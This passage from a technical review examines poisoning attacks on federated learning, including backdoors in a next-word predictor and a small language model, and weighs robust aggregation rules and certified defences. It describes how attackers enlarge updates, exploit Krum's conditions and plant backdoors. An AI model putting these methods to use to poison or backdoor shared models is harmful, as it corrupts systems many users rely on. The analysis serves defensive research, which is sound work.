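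Data poisoning did little harm even though each compromised client had 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples, hundreds of times as many as an honest client. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard 100 times an honest client's data as the practical maximum, since a phone has little time to train in each round. With up to 1% of clients compromised, even 1,000 times as much data had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. They therefore recommend limiting the number of examples each client may use. The client's own software can enforce this limit, but an attacker who edits updates can ignore it.

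### Norm bounding and other robust rules

No attack at the realistic shares of compromised clients reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets when the server used a robust aggregation rule (norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean). Even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss mostly stayed below one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran model poisoning for 5,000 rounds at a share of 0.1%, ten times their own limit, to see whether small deviations would add up. Accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5% with norm bounding.

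More elaborate rules did not always do better than simple ones when there were many attackers. On FEMNIST, with 10% of clients compromised, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding. Norm bounding also needs little computation because the server checks each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm bounding is enough to protect training on phones from untargeted attacks.

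### Training among organisations

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated cross-silo training with 50 organisations that each collect data from many users. Some users supplied mislabelled data, 100 times as much as an average user. The study found no effect, even with the plain mean, whether these users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, Houmansadr's talk about the same experiments, reports no effect with 10% of the users compromised.

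Their explanation is that honest users far outnumber dishonest ones, but this is hard to reconcile with the amounts of data. In the paper's example, each of the 50 organisations has up to 50 users, one of them dishonest. If that user supplies 100 times the average amount of data, about two thirds of the organisation's examples are poisoned. Either the experiment used less poisoned data than the paper describes, or something other than the number of honest users protected the model.

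Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning among organisations impractical, so they did not test it. An outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay unnoticed, and a dishonest member would risk breaking its contract and committing a crime. These are good reasons to expect such attacks to be rare. But a dishonest member does not have to break in, and in a federation of 50 organisations, a single member is already 2% of the clients.

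### What random selection contributes

The study attributes the robustness of training on phones to the server's random selection of clients. If a share $p$ of a large population is compromised and the server picks $n$ clients, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With 50 clients per round, this gives:

| Compromised share | Compromised clients per round, on average | Chance of at least one | Such rounds in 500 |
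|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 24 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 197 |
| 2% | 1 | 64% | 318 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% | 462 |
| 20% | 10 | over 99.99% | 500 |

A test with 20% compromised clients puts attackers in almost every round, while at 0.01% they appear in only two or three rounds of the whole run. Their rarity protects the plain mean only until one of them sends a very large malicious update.

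Client selection also helps less when rounds are larger. Deployed systems may pick 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of all clients are attackers, a round of that size has a 39% chance of including at least one, and if 0.1% are, the chance is 99%. In the study's own tests, picking more clients made model poisoning more effective against the plain mean but had no noticeable effect on the robust rules.

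A short calculation shows why norm bounding does not have this problem. If no update may be longer than $\tau$, one malicious update can move the average by at most $\tau/n$. Over $T$ rounds, the server receives $pnT$ malicious updates on average. With a server learning rate of 1, together they can directly move the model by at most

$$pnT \cdot \frac{\tau}{n} = pT\tau.$$

Norm bounding limits each update to length $\tau$. If 0.1% of clients are compromised, the attackers' combined push over 500 rounds is at most $0.5\tau$, regardless of the number of clients per round. At 20%, it is at most $100\tau$. Honest clients also have hundreds of rounds to correct a small push. A good result for norm bounding at 0.1% depends on the low share of attackers as well as the limit on length, so it is weak evidence of how well the defense would work at 20%.

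### A larger test on forum posts

Khan and colleagues had found that few papers on defences test them at this scale. In 2025 they ran a larger experiment on posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Each of the dataset's 342,477 users serves as a client, and together they have about 136 million training examples. The researchers trained a small language model for 1,500 rounds, combining the updates from 50 clients per round with the plain mean. The compromised clients used Fang's attack.

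The attack did substantial damage when 20% of the clients were compromised, but an attacker would need more than 60,000 devices to reach that share. Small shares did no measurable harm, though Khan and colleagues give the threshold as 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. Even 2% is 200 times the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. On Shejwalkar and colleagues' datasets, however, the plain mean had already lost accuracy at that limit.

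Random selection cannot explain the difference. When 2% of clients are malicious, about 64% of rounds include an attacker, and a run of 1,500 rounds contains about 1,500 malicious updates. More likely, the attack was too mild. Shejwalkar and colleagues let the attacker enlarge its update almost without limit when the server used the plain mean, whereas Fang's attack was designed to get past robust aggregation rules. Khan and colleagues do not report how large they made the malicious updates.

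Their server also used Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the size of recent updates. This limits how far a single oversized update can move the model, although a very large one could make the following steps too small. In this experiment, one attack failed at small shares in a realistic system, but the plain mean might still fail against an attacker that sends the largest update it can.

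### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

The 2022 study and the Stack Overflow test cover only untargeted attacks. In March 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues released TFLlib, a testing framework, and used it to compare backdoor attacks under ideal and practical conditions. They trained on images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), text (film reviews from IMDB and news articles from AG News) and tabular data (Purchase-100 and the hospital records in Texas-100). The server picked ten of 100 clients per round and combined their updates using FedAvg, without any defence.

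Under ideal conditions, the clients had IID data (except on FEMNIST), identical devices and reliable connections. Under practical conditions, the data were uneven, slower devices did less local training, and clients with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates. Compromised clients took part only when the server selected them, had access only to one another's updates and could not enlarge their own.

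#### How often attackers take part

Many earlier backdoor tests fix the number of attackers in every round, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues show can be unrealistic. An attacker would have to compromise about 70 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten selected.

Their second example is misleading. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five given rounds in a row. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to be present each time. With ten compromised clients among the 100, the chance of at least one in a round is

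$$1 - \binom{90}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.67,$$

and the chance for five rounds in a row is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. Over 500 rounds, such a streak is almost certain to occur somewhere. Random selection makes an attacker's timing unpredictable, but it does not prevent sustained attacks at the shares that TFLlib tests.

#### Which backdoors survived

Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the data:

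- On Texas-100, the edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs, remained effective at every share of compromised clients. DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker.
- On Purchase-100, model replacement largely failed. DBA did well at one share but, as described earlier, ruined the model's ordinary accuracy there.
- On CIFAR-10, IMDB and AG News, several attacks still had high success rates.

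Success rates also varied widely between rounds on both image datasets and both tabular ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk of poisoning, but backdoors remain a real threat. The most worrying attacks succeed steadily without lowering ordinary accuracy, such as the edge-case attack on Texas-100 and the stronger attacks on text.

Several practical conditions changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them weakened the attacks. The ban on enlarged updates matters especially for model replacement. Without such updates, that attack is little more than ordinary training on backdoored data, so its failure is unsurprising. If the server had no defence, an attacker's only reason to stop enlarging its updates would be to avoid damaging the model's ordinary accuracy.

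TFLlib's conditions are also only partly realistic. Its Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 makes the clients' data more even than the FLPoison benchmark's 0.5. With 100 clients, the smallest possible share of attackers is 1%, and the tests went up to 10%. These shares are 10 to 1,000 times the limits in the 2022 study. Chen, Zhao and colleagues have not yet published their results for untargeted attacks, so TFLlib neither confirms nor contradicts that study.

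### What deployed platforms use

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the plain mean was the only aggregation rule in practical use, citing Gboard, Siri, WeBank and IBM. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list the features of 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three include aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning. IBM's platform has Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic platform Flower have both Krum and Bulyan. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list no such defence for the other 11, including Google's TensorFlow Federated, WeBank's FATE and Baidu's PaddleFL.

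The list describes what the software offers, which may differ from what companies enable. Some of the platforms, including Google's, are simulators for research. The list may also understate the protection available. Seven of the nine industrial platforms support differential privacy, and training methods that protect a client's whole contribution usually limit the length of each update before adding noise. Limiting the length is the same operation as norm bounding, even if its purpose is privacy.

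Cost is one reason why companies avoid the more elaborate defences. According to Khan and colleagues, some defences, such as FLDetector and FedRecover, would not work on phones at all because they need a history of each client's updates. Four of the nine industrial platforms also support secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server then cannot run Krum or the median in the usual way, because both need individual updates.

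Shejwalkar and colleagues cite no documented case of someone poisoning a deployed federated system, and neither do Chen, Zhao and colleagues. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company might not notice a small loss of accuracy, or might not publish an attack it discovered.

### Realistic and worst-case attackers

The argument that attackers control only a small share of clients assumes that every compromised client requires a real device. If a server accepts any program that follows its protocol, one computer can pose as thousands of clients. The PoisonedFL attack relies on such fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that deployed systems keep them out, although they cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. They say that a provider with millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before it deploys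 federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it means that their limits on the share of compromised clients apply only to systems with effective checks.

Backdoors, however, may need very few attackers. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues described earlier, eight compromised clients among about 80,000 were enough to make a backdoor in a next-word predictor succeed half the time. That is about 0.01% of clients, the limit for model poisoning in the 2022 study. In *Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a single malicious client enlarges its update to make the model misclassify a few chosen inputs. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) report in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* that such targeted attacks work even against aggregation rules designed to withstand Byzantine clients.

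Houmansadr replies that these attacks affect too few inputs to matter much. In the earlier work cited in the talk, attackers caused between 0.002 and 0.02 successful backdoors per poisoned example, so they needed 50 to 500 examples for each wrong answer. This ratio fairly measures the disruption an attacker can cause, but a fraudster may need only one wrong answer from a credit-risk model. Norm bounding would restrict these attackers too, since many of them depend on enlarged updates. The 2022 study did not test how small an update can plant a backdoor, so its conclusion about norm bounding doesn't extend to these attacks.

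There is also a general argument for testing against attackers stronger than anyone expects, which is that future attacks may do more damage with fewer clients. Testing with 20% compromised clients leaves a margin for this. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that results from such tests do not carry over to deployed systems and encourage defences that reduce accuracy and take more computing time. In *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, Shejwalkar (2023) goes further and says that many of the strong attackers in the literature and the defences against them are of little practical use.

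The two sides are partly answering different questions. A researcher can find flaws in a defence faster by assuming a strong attacker, while a company deciding whether to pay for that defence needs to know what a plausible attacker could do. Testers can serve both purposes by raising the share of compromised clients until the defence fails, then estimating the cost of reaching that share. For example, if a defence fails at 5% in a system with a million phones, an attacker would need to add about 50,000, which would cost roughly $1.3 million before labour. The company can then judge whether anyone would spend that much.

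Finally, even a small loss of accuracy may matter in a system with a billion users. To explain why untargeted attacks deserve attention, Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant, because a competitor could benefit from it. That loss of 3 to 7 points is about as large as several that they report for the plain mean and describe as low. With norm bounding, the losses at realistic shares of compromised clients were at most about one point. By their own standard, then, the study supports using norm bounding on phones much more strongly than it supports leaving the plain mean undefended.

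## Formal guarantees and how they differ from attack tests

Every result so far comes from attacks that somebody ran. A mathematical guarantee covers every attack its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but it applies only where those assumptions hold.

Let $W$ be the accuracy that a defended model keeps under the most harmful attack its threat model permits. Nobody can measure $W$ directly, because that would mean trying every possible attack. If one permitted attack leaves the model at 70%, $W$ is at most 70%. If a proof shows that no permitted attack can push accuracy below 40%, $W$ is at least 40%. The proof supplies a floor and the test a ceiling:

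$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; W \;\le\; \text{lowest accuracy measured under attack}$$

The 30-point gap may mean that the proof is too cautious and the model would keep nearly 70% under any attack, or that the tester missed an attack that would take it down to 40%. The two numbers are not enough to tell which. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound on $W$ and a tighter proof would raise the lower bound, but $W$ itself would stay the same.

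Certified accuracy and accuracy measured under attack are comparable only if they refer to the same model, test inputs and threat model. If the measured accuracy is lower than the certified accuracy by more than chance can explain, the attack has violated an assumption of the guarantee, or the proof or code contains an error.

Many proofs about aggregation rules are convergence results. They bound how far a rule's output can stray from the mean of the honest clients' updates, and therefore how close training gets to a point where the loss stops falling, but they do not guarantee a minimum accuracy. Certificates, which came later, cover individual predictions.

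### Conditions for Krum and the trimmed mean

Blanchard and colleagues proved a convergence result for Krum. Suppose honest clients send independent estimates of the true gradient $g$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every one of the model's $d$ parameters. If $n > 2f + 2$, Krum's average output lies within $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ of $g$, where

$$\eta^2 = 2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

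The guarantee also requires this distance to be smaller than the length of $g$, because only then is Krum's average output certain to point in roughly the right direction. With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, $\eta$ is about 36, so the typical distance between an honest client's estimate and the true gradient $g$, which is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, must be less than about 1/36 of the length of $g$.

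Clients can reduce the noise in their gradients by averaging over more examples. If the error in a gradient computed from one example is typically as large as $g$ itself, each client needs batches of about 1,300 examples. When $g$ has shrunk to half its length, each client needs four times as many. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) restates the guarantee that the true gradients converge to zero when the condition holds. The condition can continue to hold as the gradients approach zero only if the noise shrinks with them.

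For the trimmed mean, the server has to drop at least as many values at each end as there are compromised clients. The analysis in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* also assumes IID data and gradients in which extreme values are exponentially rare. If each client has $s$ examples and a share $p$ of the clients is compromised, the error is of the order of

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}},$$

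leaving out constants and logarithms. The second term is the ordinary sampling error from a finite amount of data. The first comes from the attackers, and recruiting more clients does not reduce it if the same share of them is compromised. Giving each client four times as much data halves both terms. The median needs weaker assumptions but adds a third term, $1/s$.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that without the assumption about extreme values, when only the variance of the gradients is limited, the errors of both rules can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$. For the digit-recognition network with 1.66 million parameters mentioned at the start, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 1,300.

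### A general bound

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced these separate conditions with one that assumes nothing about how the updates are distributed. A rule $A$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and any group $S$ of $n - f$ of them with mean $\bar\Delta_S$,

$$\lVert A(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2.$$

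The squared deviation is then at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. This bound must hold for every group of that size because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. The values of $\kappa$ don't grow with the number of parameters, but the variance is a sum over all parameters, so the permitted deviation can still be large.

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose a model has one parameter, 20 of the 100 clients may be compromised, and the server receives 80 zeros and 20 ones. If the attackers sent the ones, all the honest clients agree on zero, so the rule must return exactly zero. But the attackers might instead have sent 20 of the zeros. The honest updates are then 60 zeros and 20 ones, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared deviation of the rule's output from that mean is 0.0625, which is a third of the variance, and $f/(n-2f)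 = 20/(100-40)$ is also a third.

Allouah and colleagues then bounded the error of a whole training run. They assume that every client computes its gradient on all its data in every round, and that the honest clients' gradients never differ from their mean by more than $G^2$ on average, measured as a squared distance. After $T$ rounds, the server can pick a model $\hat w$ for which

$$\lVert \nabla L_H(\hat w) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4C\,(L_H(w_0) - L^*)}{T}.$$

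Here $L_H$ is the honest clients' average loss, $L^*$ is its lowest value, and $C$ is an upper limit on how quickly the gradients change as the model changes. More training shrinks the second term but does not change the first.

Some error of this kind is unavoidable. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) designed attacks that got past the defences of the time when honest clients had different data. Allouah and colleagues take from this work the result that no learning algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$. This limit is four times as high if the clients' gradients are twice as far apart. A defence that leaves some damage when clients' data differ may therefore already be as good as possible.

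### What a bound on distance leaves open

When the honest mean is shorter than the limit on the deviation, the aggregate can stay within that limit and still point in the wrong direction. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta designed inner-product manipulation to exploit this. In their example, described earlier, the honest mean was 0.22 and Krum selected −0.1, which moves the model the wrong way. The squared deviation is about three times the variance of the honest values, so a guarantee with $\kappa = 3$ or more would allow it.

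Bareilles and colleagues use a similar construction to show that Multi-Krum cannot reach the best possible $\kappa$. Suppose 20 honest clients send −1, 60 honest clients send 0, and 20 attackers send a value just below 1. Multi-Krum averages 80 updates and drops the honest clients at −1 because they lie very slightly further from the zeros than the attackers do. The honest mean is −0.25, but Multi-Krum returns almost +0.25, which reverses the direction of the update. The squared deviation from the honest mean is four times what the lower limit on $\kappa$ allows.

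$\kappa$ also does not predict how rules compare in a test. Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them compromised, and very uneven data. The table lists each rule's formula for $\kappa$, without constants, and its accuracy under the most harmful of the five attacks. Plain averaging reached 98% without an attack. The last column gives the accuracy with nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server first replaces each update with the average of the 13 updates closest to it, counting itself. In the formulas, $r = f/(n-2f)$.

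| Aggregation rule | $\kappa$, without constants | Value here | Lowest accuracy | Lowest accuracy with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.64 | 27% | 79% |
| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.44 | 10% | 70% |
| Median | $(1+r)^2$ | 2.09 | 19% | 75% |
| Geometric median | $(1+r)^2$ | 2.09 | 58% | 75% |

The median and the geometric median have the same formula for their formal guarantees, but their results in the attack tests differ by 39 points. The trimmed mean has the best formula, close to the limit of 0.44, but its result still fell to 27%.

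Mixing helped all four rules, but the improvement for the trimmed mean does not follow from the proof. Under the proof, mixing changes $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$. With four of 17 clients compromised, the fraction is about 2.5, so the guaranteed limit is looser with mixing than without it. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might capture the improvement. Until someone does this analysis, the evidence for mixing in such a small federation comes from the test.

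A poor model can also have a small gradient, since a small gradient means only that small changes to the parameters would hardly reduce the honest clients' loss. The honest clients' data contain no backdoor triggers, so their loss is weak evidence of how the model treats triggered inputs.

### Certificates from voting

In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) object that robust aggregation rules limit changes to the model's parameters but do not guarantee any of its predictions. They instead train many models, each on a small group of clients, and have the models vote on every input. A compromised client can influence only the models trained on groups that include it.

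The proof is simplest when the groups of clients do not overlap, as in one version of *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the server trains 100 models, each on a separate group. For a certain image, 60 models vote for the right label, 30 for the runner-up and 10 for other labels. In the worst case, each compromised client is in a different group and switches its model's vote from the right label to the runner-up. With $m$ such clients, the right label has $60 - m$ votes and the runner-up has $30 + m$.

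Fourteen compromised clients leave 46 votes against 44, so they cannot alter the result, whatever they send. Fifteen produce a tie, which FLCert settles in favour of the class with the lower number. The certificate therefore covers 15 clients if that happens to be the right label and 14 otherwise. If $n_y$ and $n_z$ are the votes for the winning label $y$ and the runner-up $z$, the number of clients covered is

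$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - [z < y]}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the runner-up has the lower class number and 0 if not.

Suppose a tester compromises 25 clients, flips the labels in their data and finds that the ensemble still gives the right answer. The attack may have switched only ten votes, leaving 50 for the right label and 40 for the wrong one. This result doesn't show that the ensemble would withstand other attacks by 25 clients. If an attack switched all 25 votes, the count would be 35 to 55 and the ensemble would misclassify the image.

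Certified accuracy at $m$ is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certificate covering at least $m$ compromised clients. In the 2021 version, the groups overlap because the server draws each one at random. Cao, Jia and Gong trained 500 models on MNIST, each with ten of 1,000 clients. Certified accuracy was 88% at $m = 20$. When the clients' data were much more uneven, it was 83% at $m = 10$.

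Certified accuracy drops to zero at 61 compromised clients because of the counting argument, though a real attack by 61 clients might do little damage. About 47% of all possible groups of ten then contain at least one compromised client, so the certificate requires the winning label to lead by about 94% of the votes. The 500 models are only a sample of the possible groups, and at the required confidence even a unanimous vote among them guarantees a slightly smaller lead than that.

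With smaller groups, a certificate can cover more compromised clients, because each one influences a smaller share of the models. Cao, Zhang and colleagues divided 1,000 clients into 500 groups of about two and report a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST with 100 clients compromised. Elsewhere in the paper, the highest value for the same setting is 74%, on non-IID MNIST, so the 81% probably refers to IID data. On MNIST, random groups of the same average size certified fewer predictions when there were few attackers but more when there were many.

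The method works less well with few clients. For CIFAR-10, Cao, Zhang and colleagues divided 100 clients into 20 groups, so even a unanimous vote guarantees a prediction against at most ten compromised clients. The version with random groups could not guarantee robustness on this dataset against even one compromised client, because 20 models are too few to estimate the vote shares reliably. Using more groups would raise the limit, but each model would learn from fewer clients and make more mistakes.

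Cao, Jia and Gong also proved that no one can improve the certificate for random groups without assuming something about how each group trains its model. For any number of attackers above the certified limit, some training method would let them change the result or force a tie. The method in use may be harder to attack. For example, a group that uses a robust aggregation rule might resist a single attacker, but the certificate does not account for this.

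These certificates cover both backdoors and untargeted attacks, but they guarantee only that poisoning won't change the ensemble's prediction for a given input. If a trigger already fools honestly trained models, as IBA's triggers did on CIFAR-10, the ensemble can misclassify triggered images even with no compromised clients.

### Certificates from clipping and noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies one model against backdoors of limited size. After each round, the server scales down the model's parameter vector, if necessary, so that its length is at most $\rho$, then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, and the copies vote on each input.

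The proof has two steps. Clipping and noise keep the model trained on poisoned data statistically close to the one that clean data would have produced. If the two are close enough and one label wins the vote clearly, both must give the same answer. The result is a radius for each test input. As long as the attackers changed each poisoned training example by less than this distance, the prediction stands:

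$$\text{RAD} = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)\sigma^2}{2R\,\ell^2 \sum_i u_i^2 \, \prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1\right)}}$$

Here, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two labels, $R$ is the number of attackers, and $\ell$ measures how strongly the gradient reacts to a change in an example. For attacker $i$, $u_i$ is its weight in the average times its scaling factor, number of local steps, learning rate and share of poisoned examples. The product in the formula runs over the rounds after the attack, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

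An invented example uses the usual settings, $\rho = 15$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, and a logistic regression model, for which $\ell$ is about 16. One of 20 equally weighted clients poisons a tenth of its examples, takes ten local steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and multiplies its update by ten. If the top two labels get 70% and 10% of the votes, the radius is about 0.05. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, and turning a 5 × 5 square of them white is a change of length 5. A radius large enough to cover that square would take about 100 times as much noise.

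*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found the same difficulty in practice. When the noise was large enough for the radius to cover the whole trigger, CRFL stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

According to the formula, clean training after the attack should also enlarge the radius, since each later round multiplies the denominator by a factor below 1. Xie, Chen and colleagues saw no such growth in the largest radius and blame numerical problems, but when $\rho/\sigma$ is 1,500, the factor is so close to 1 that the formula itself predicts almost no growth. At a ratio of 3, the factor is 0.9973, and 100 further rounds would enlarge the radius by about 14%.

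The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. This is true of logistic regression, the only kind of model in the CRFL experiments, but not of neural networks in general. The proof further assumes that all attackers act together in a single round. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest applying the argument again for each additional attack.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one client is compromised, because a malicious client can change its data without limit. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports 59% to 70% for CRFL and 73% to 76% for its own method, but under a different threat model that covers only backdoors within a certain radius. Some of the radii in the 2024 results are negative, which is impossible for a distance, so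 it is unclear how large a backdoor they cover.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy can also provide a certificate if it protects each client's whole contribution. The server limits the length of every update and adds noise to the sum, so the trained model depends little on any one client, including one an attacker controls. Xie, Long and colleagues (2023) worked out how strong this guarantee is in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*.

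If replacing one client can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, replacing $k$ clients can change it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. (The full definition adds a small term, $\delta$, which the following leaves out.) Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities, over the random noise in training, that the model gives the top label and the runner-up. In the worst case, the attackers divide the first by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply the second by it. The top label stays ahead as long as

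$$k < \frac{\ln(p_A/p_B)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With probabilities of 90% and 5% and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the certificate covers two compromised clients. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$ it covers none.

More noise also lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, so it does not always help. If lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.25 brought the probabilities down to 40% and 30%, the certificate would again cover no attackers. Xie, Long and colleagues found that, as a result, moderately strong privacy certified the most predictions. Uneven client data also made the model less accurate, which reduced the number of attackers a certificate could cover.

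The second guarantee limits how much the attacker can gain. Suppose the attacker wants to reduce some loss, such as the model's error in giving the backdoor's answer. With $k$ compromised clients, the expected loss can't fall below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value without an attack. For two compromised clients and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this minimum is 37% of the no-attack value. Stronger privacy always improves this guarantee, since the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being accurate.

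Xie, Long and colleagues also ran real attacks and compared the results with this limit. The results were generally close to the limit when few clients were compromised or the attack was strong. The gap was wider when there were many attackers and the attack was weak. A small gap means that no permitted attack can do much better than those tested, and that the proof is not much too cautious.

### What certification costs

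Defenses with formal guarantees reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, the voting ensemble 74.2% and CRFL 64.1%. The ensemble is less accurate than plain averaging because each of its models learns from only some of the clients.

In the same study, no attack reduced accuracy under norm bounding by more than about one point at the shares of compromised clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. An operator who expects attackers no stronger than those would lose far more accuracy to certification than to poisoning. However, a better attack could reduce accuracy further, so the accuracy measured in these tests is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

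Voting also takes memory and computing time, because a device has to store every model in the ensemble and run them all for each prediction. An ensemble of 500 five-megabyte models takes up 2.5 gigabytes, which is a serious obstacle on a phone, though less so on a server. Cao, Zhang and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel. Training need not take more work, since each client in the version with separate groups trains only one model, and small groups need fewer rounds. When each client did the same amount of work as in ordinary training, their ensemble reached a certified accuracy of 73% on MNIST with 100 compromised clients, one point below its best.

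Newer certificates achieve more in centralised training. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts large pretrained models to new tasks from a few examples, and uses text descriptions of the classes to reduce the influence of poisoned examples. On CIFAR-FS, a set of small images for learning from few examples, its certified accuracy is 96% at a poisoning size of three, about a third higher than that of the earlier method FCert. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors using f-divergences, the family of statistical distances that includes the one in CRFL's proof.

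Certificates that cover a limited number of poisoned examples do not apply directly to federated learning, where a single compromised client can poison all its data or send an update that no data would produce. Starting each member of an ensemble from a pretrained model may be more useful, because a handful of clients might then be enough to train each member well, which would reduce the loss of accuracy. The certificate would then depend on nobody having poisoned the pretrained model.

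### How assumptions fail

The easiest assumption to break is the limit on the number of compromised clients. A certificate that covers up to 100 compromised clients out of 1,000 guarantees nothing if an attacker registers 300 fake accounts, and the operator cannot tell from the proof whether this has happened.

Other assumptions concern where the bad values are. Krum's proof requires all of them to come from a minority of clients. If a transmission fault instead damages a different parameter in each client's update, every update is partly wrong, and Krum has to choose one of them. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proves that any rule that returns one of the received updates fails under this kind of corruption. The median can tolerate it because each parameter still has a large majority of correct values.

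FLCert's guarantee requires a group without compromised clients to train exactly the same model whether or not other groups are under attack. Cao, Zhang and colleagues fix the random seeds in their experiments to ensure this. Real phones lose their connection or run out of battery, so two runs with the same honest clients would not produce identical models, and some votes could change for reasons the proof does not account for.

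Shejwalkar writes that the theoretical guarantees of earlier defences proved brittle against the attackers they were meant to stop. An attack can succeed even when the theorem behind a defence is true, either because the honest updates were noisier than the theorem allows or because the theorem does not guarantee an accurate model.

### Why each still needs the other

Attack tests can expose errors in the finished software, which a proof about the algorithm does not cover. If a program mistakenly placed some clients in two groups, FLCert's certificate for separate groups would no longer apply, and there would be no visible sign of the error. An attack test would reveal it if accuracy fell below the certified level. Tests can also show what happens when there are more attackers than the certificate covers. For the ensemble on MNIST, certified accuracy is zero with 61 compromised clients, and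 only attacks can show whether the model would then fail or lose just a percentage point or two of accuracy.

A proof can reveal a weakness before anyone has found an attack that uses it. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a large reversed gradient, which Krum discarded. But their proof required the true gradient to be large compared with the noise, a condition that tends to fail late in training. Two years later, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta defeated Krum with small reversed gradients that exploit this failure. A tester who had used the condition to decide where to attack could have found the problem much earlier.

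Attack tests and formal proofs can support different conclusions about the plain mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that their experiments contradict earlier claims that plain averaging cannot converge with even one compromised client. But Blanchard and colleagues proved that one client who knows the other updates can set the mean to any value, and that proof still holds. The experiments show only how well the model performs when the server seldom selects such a client.
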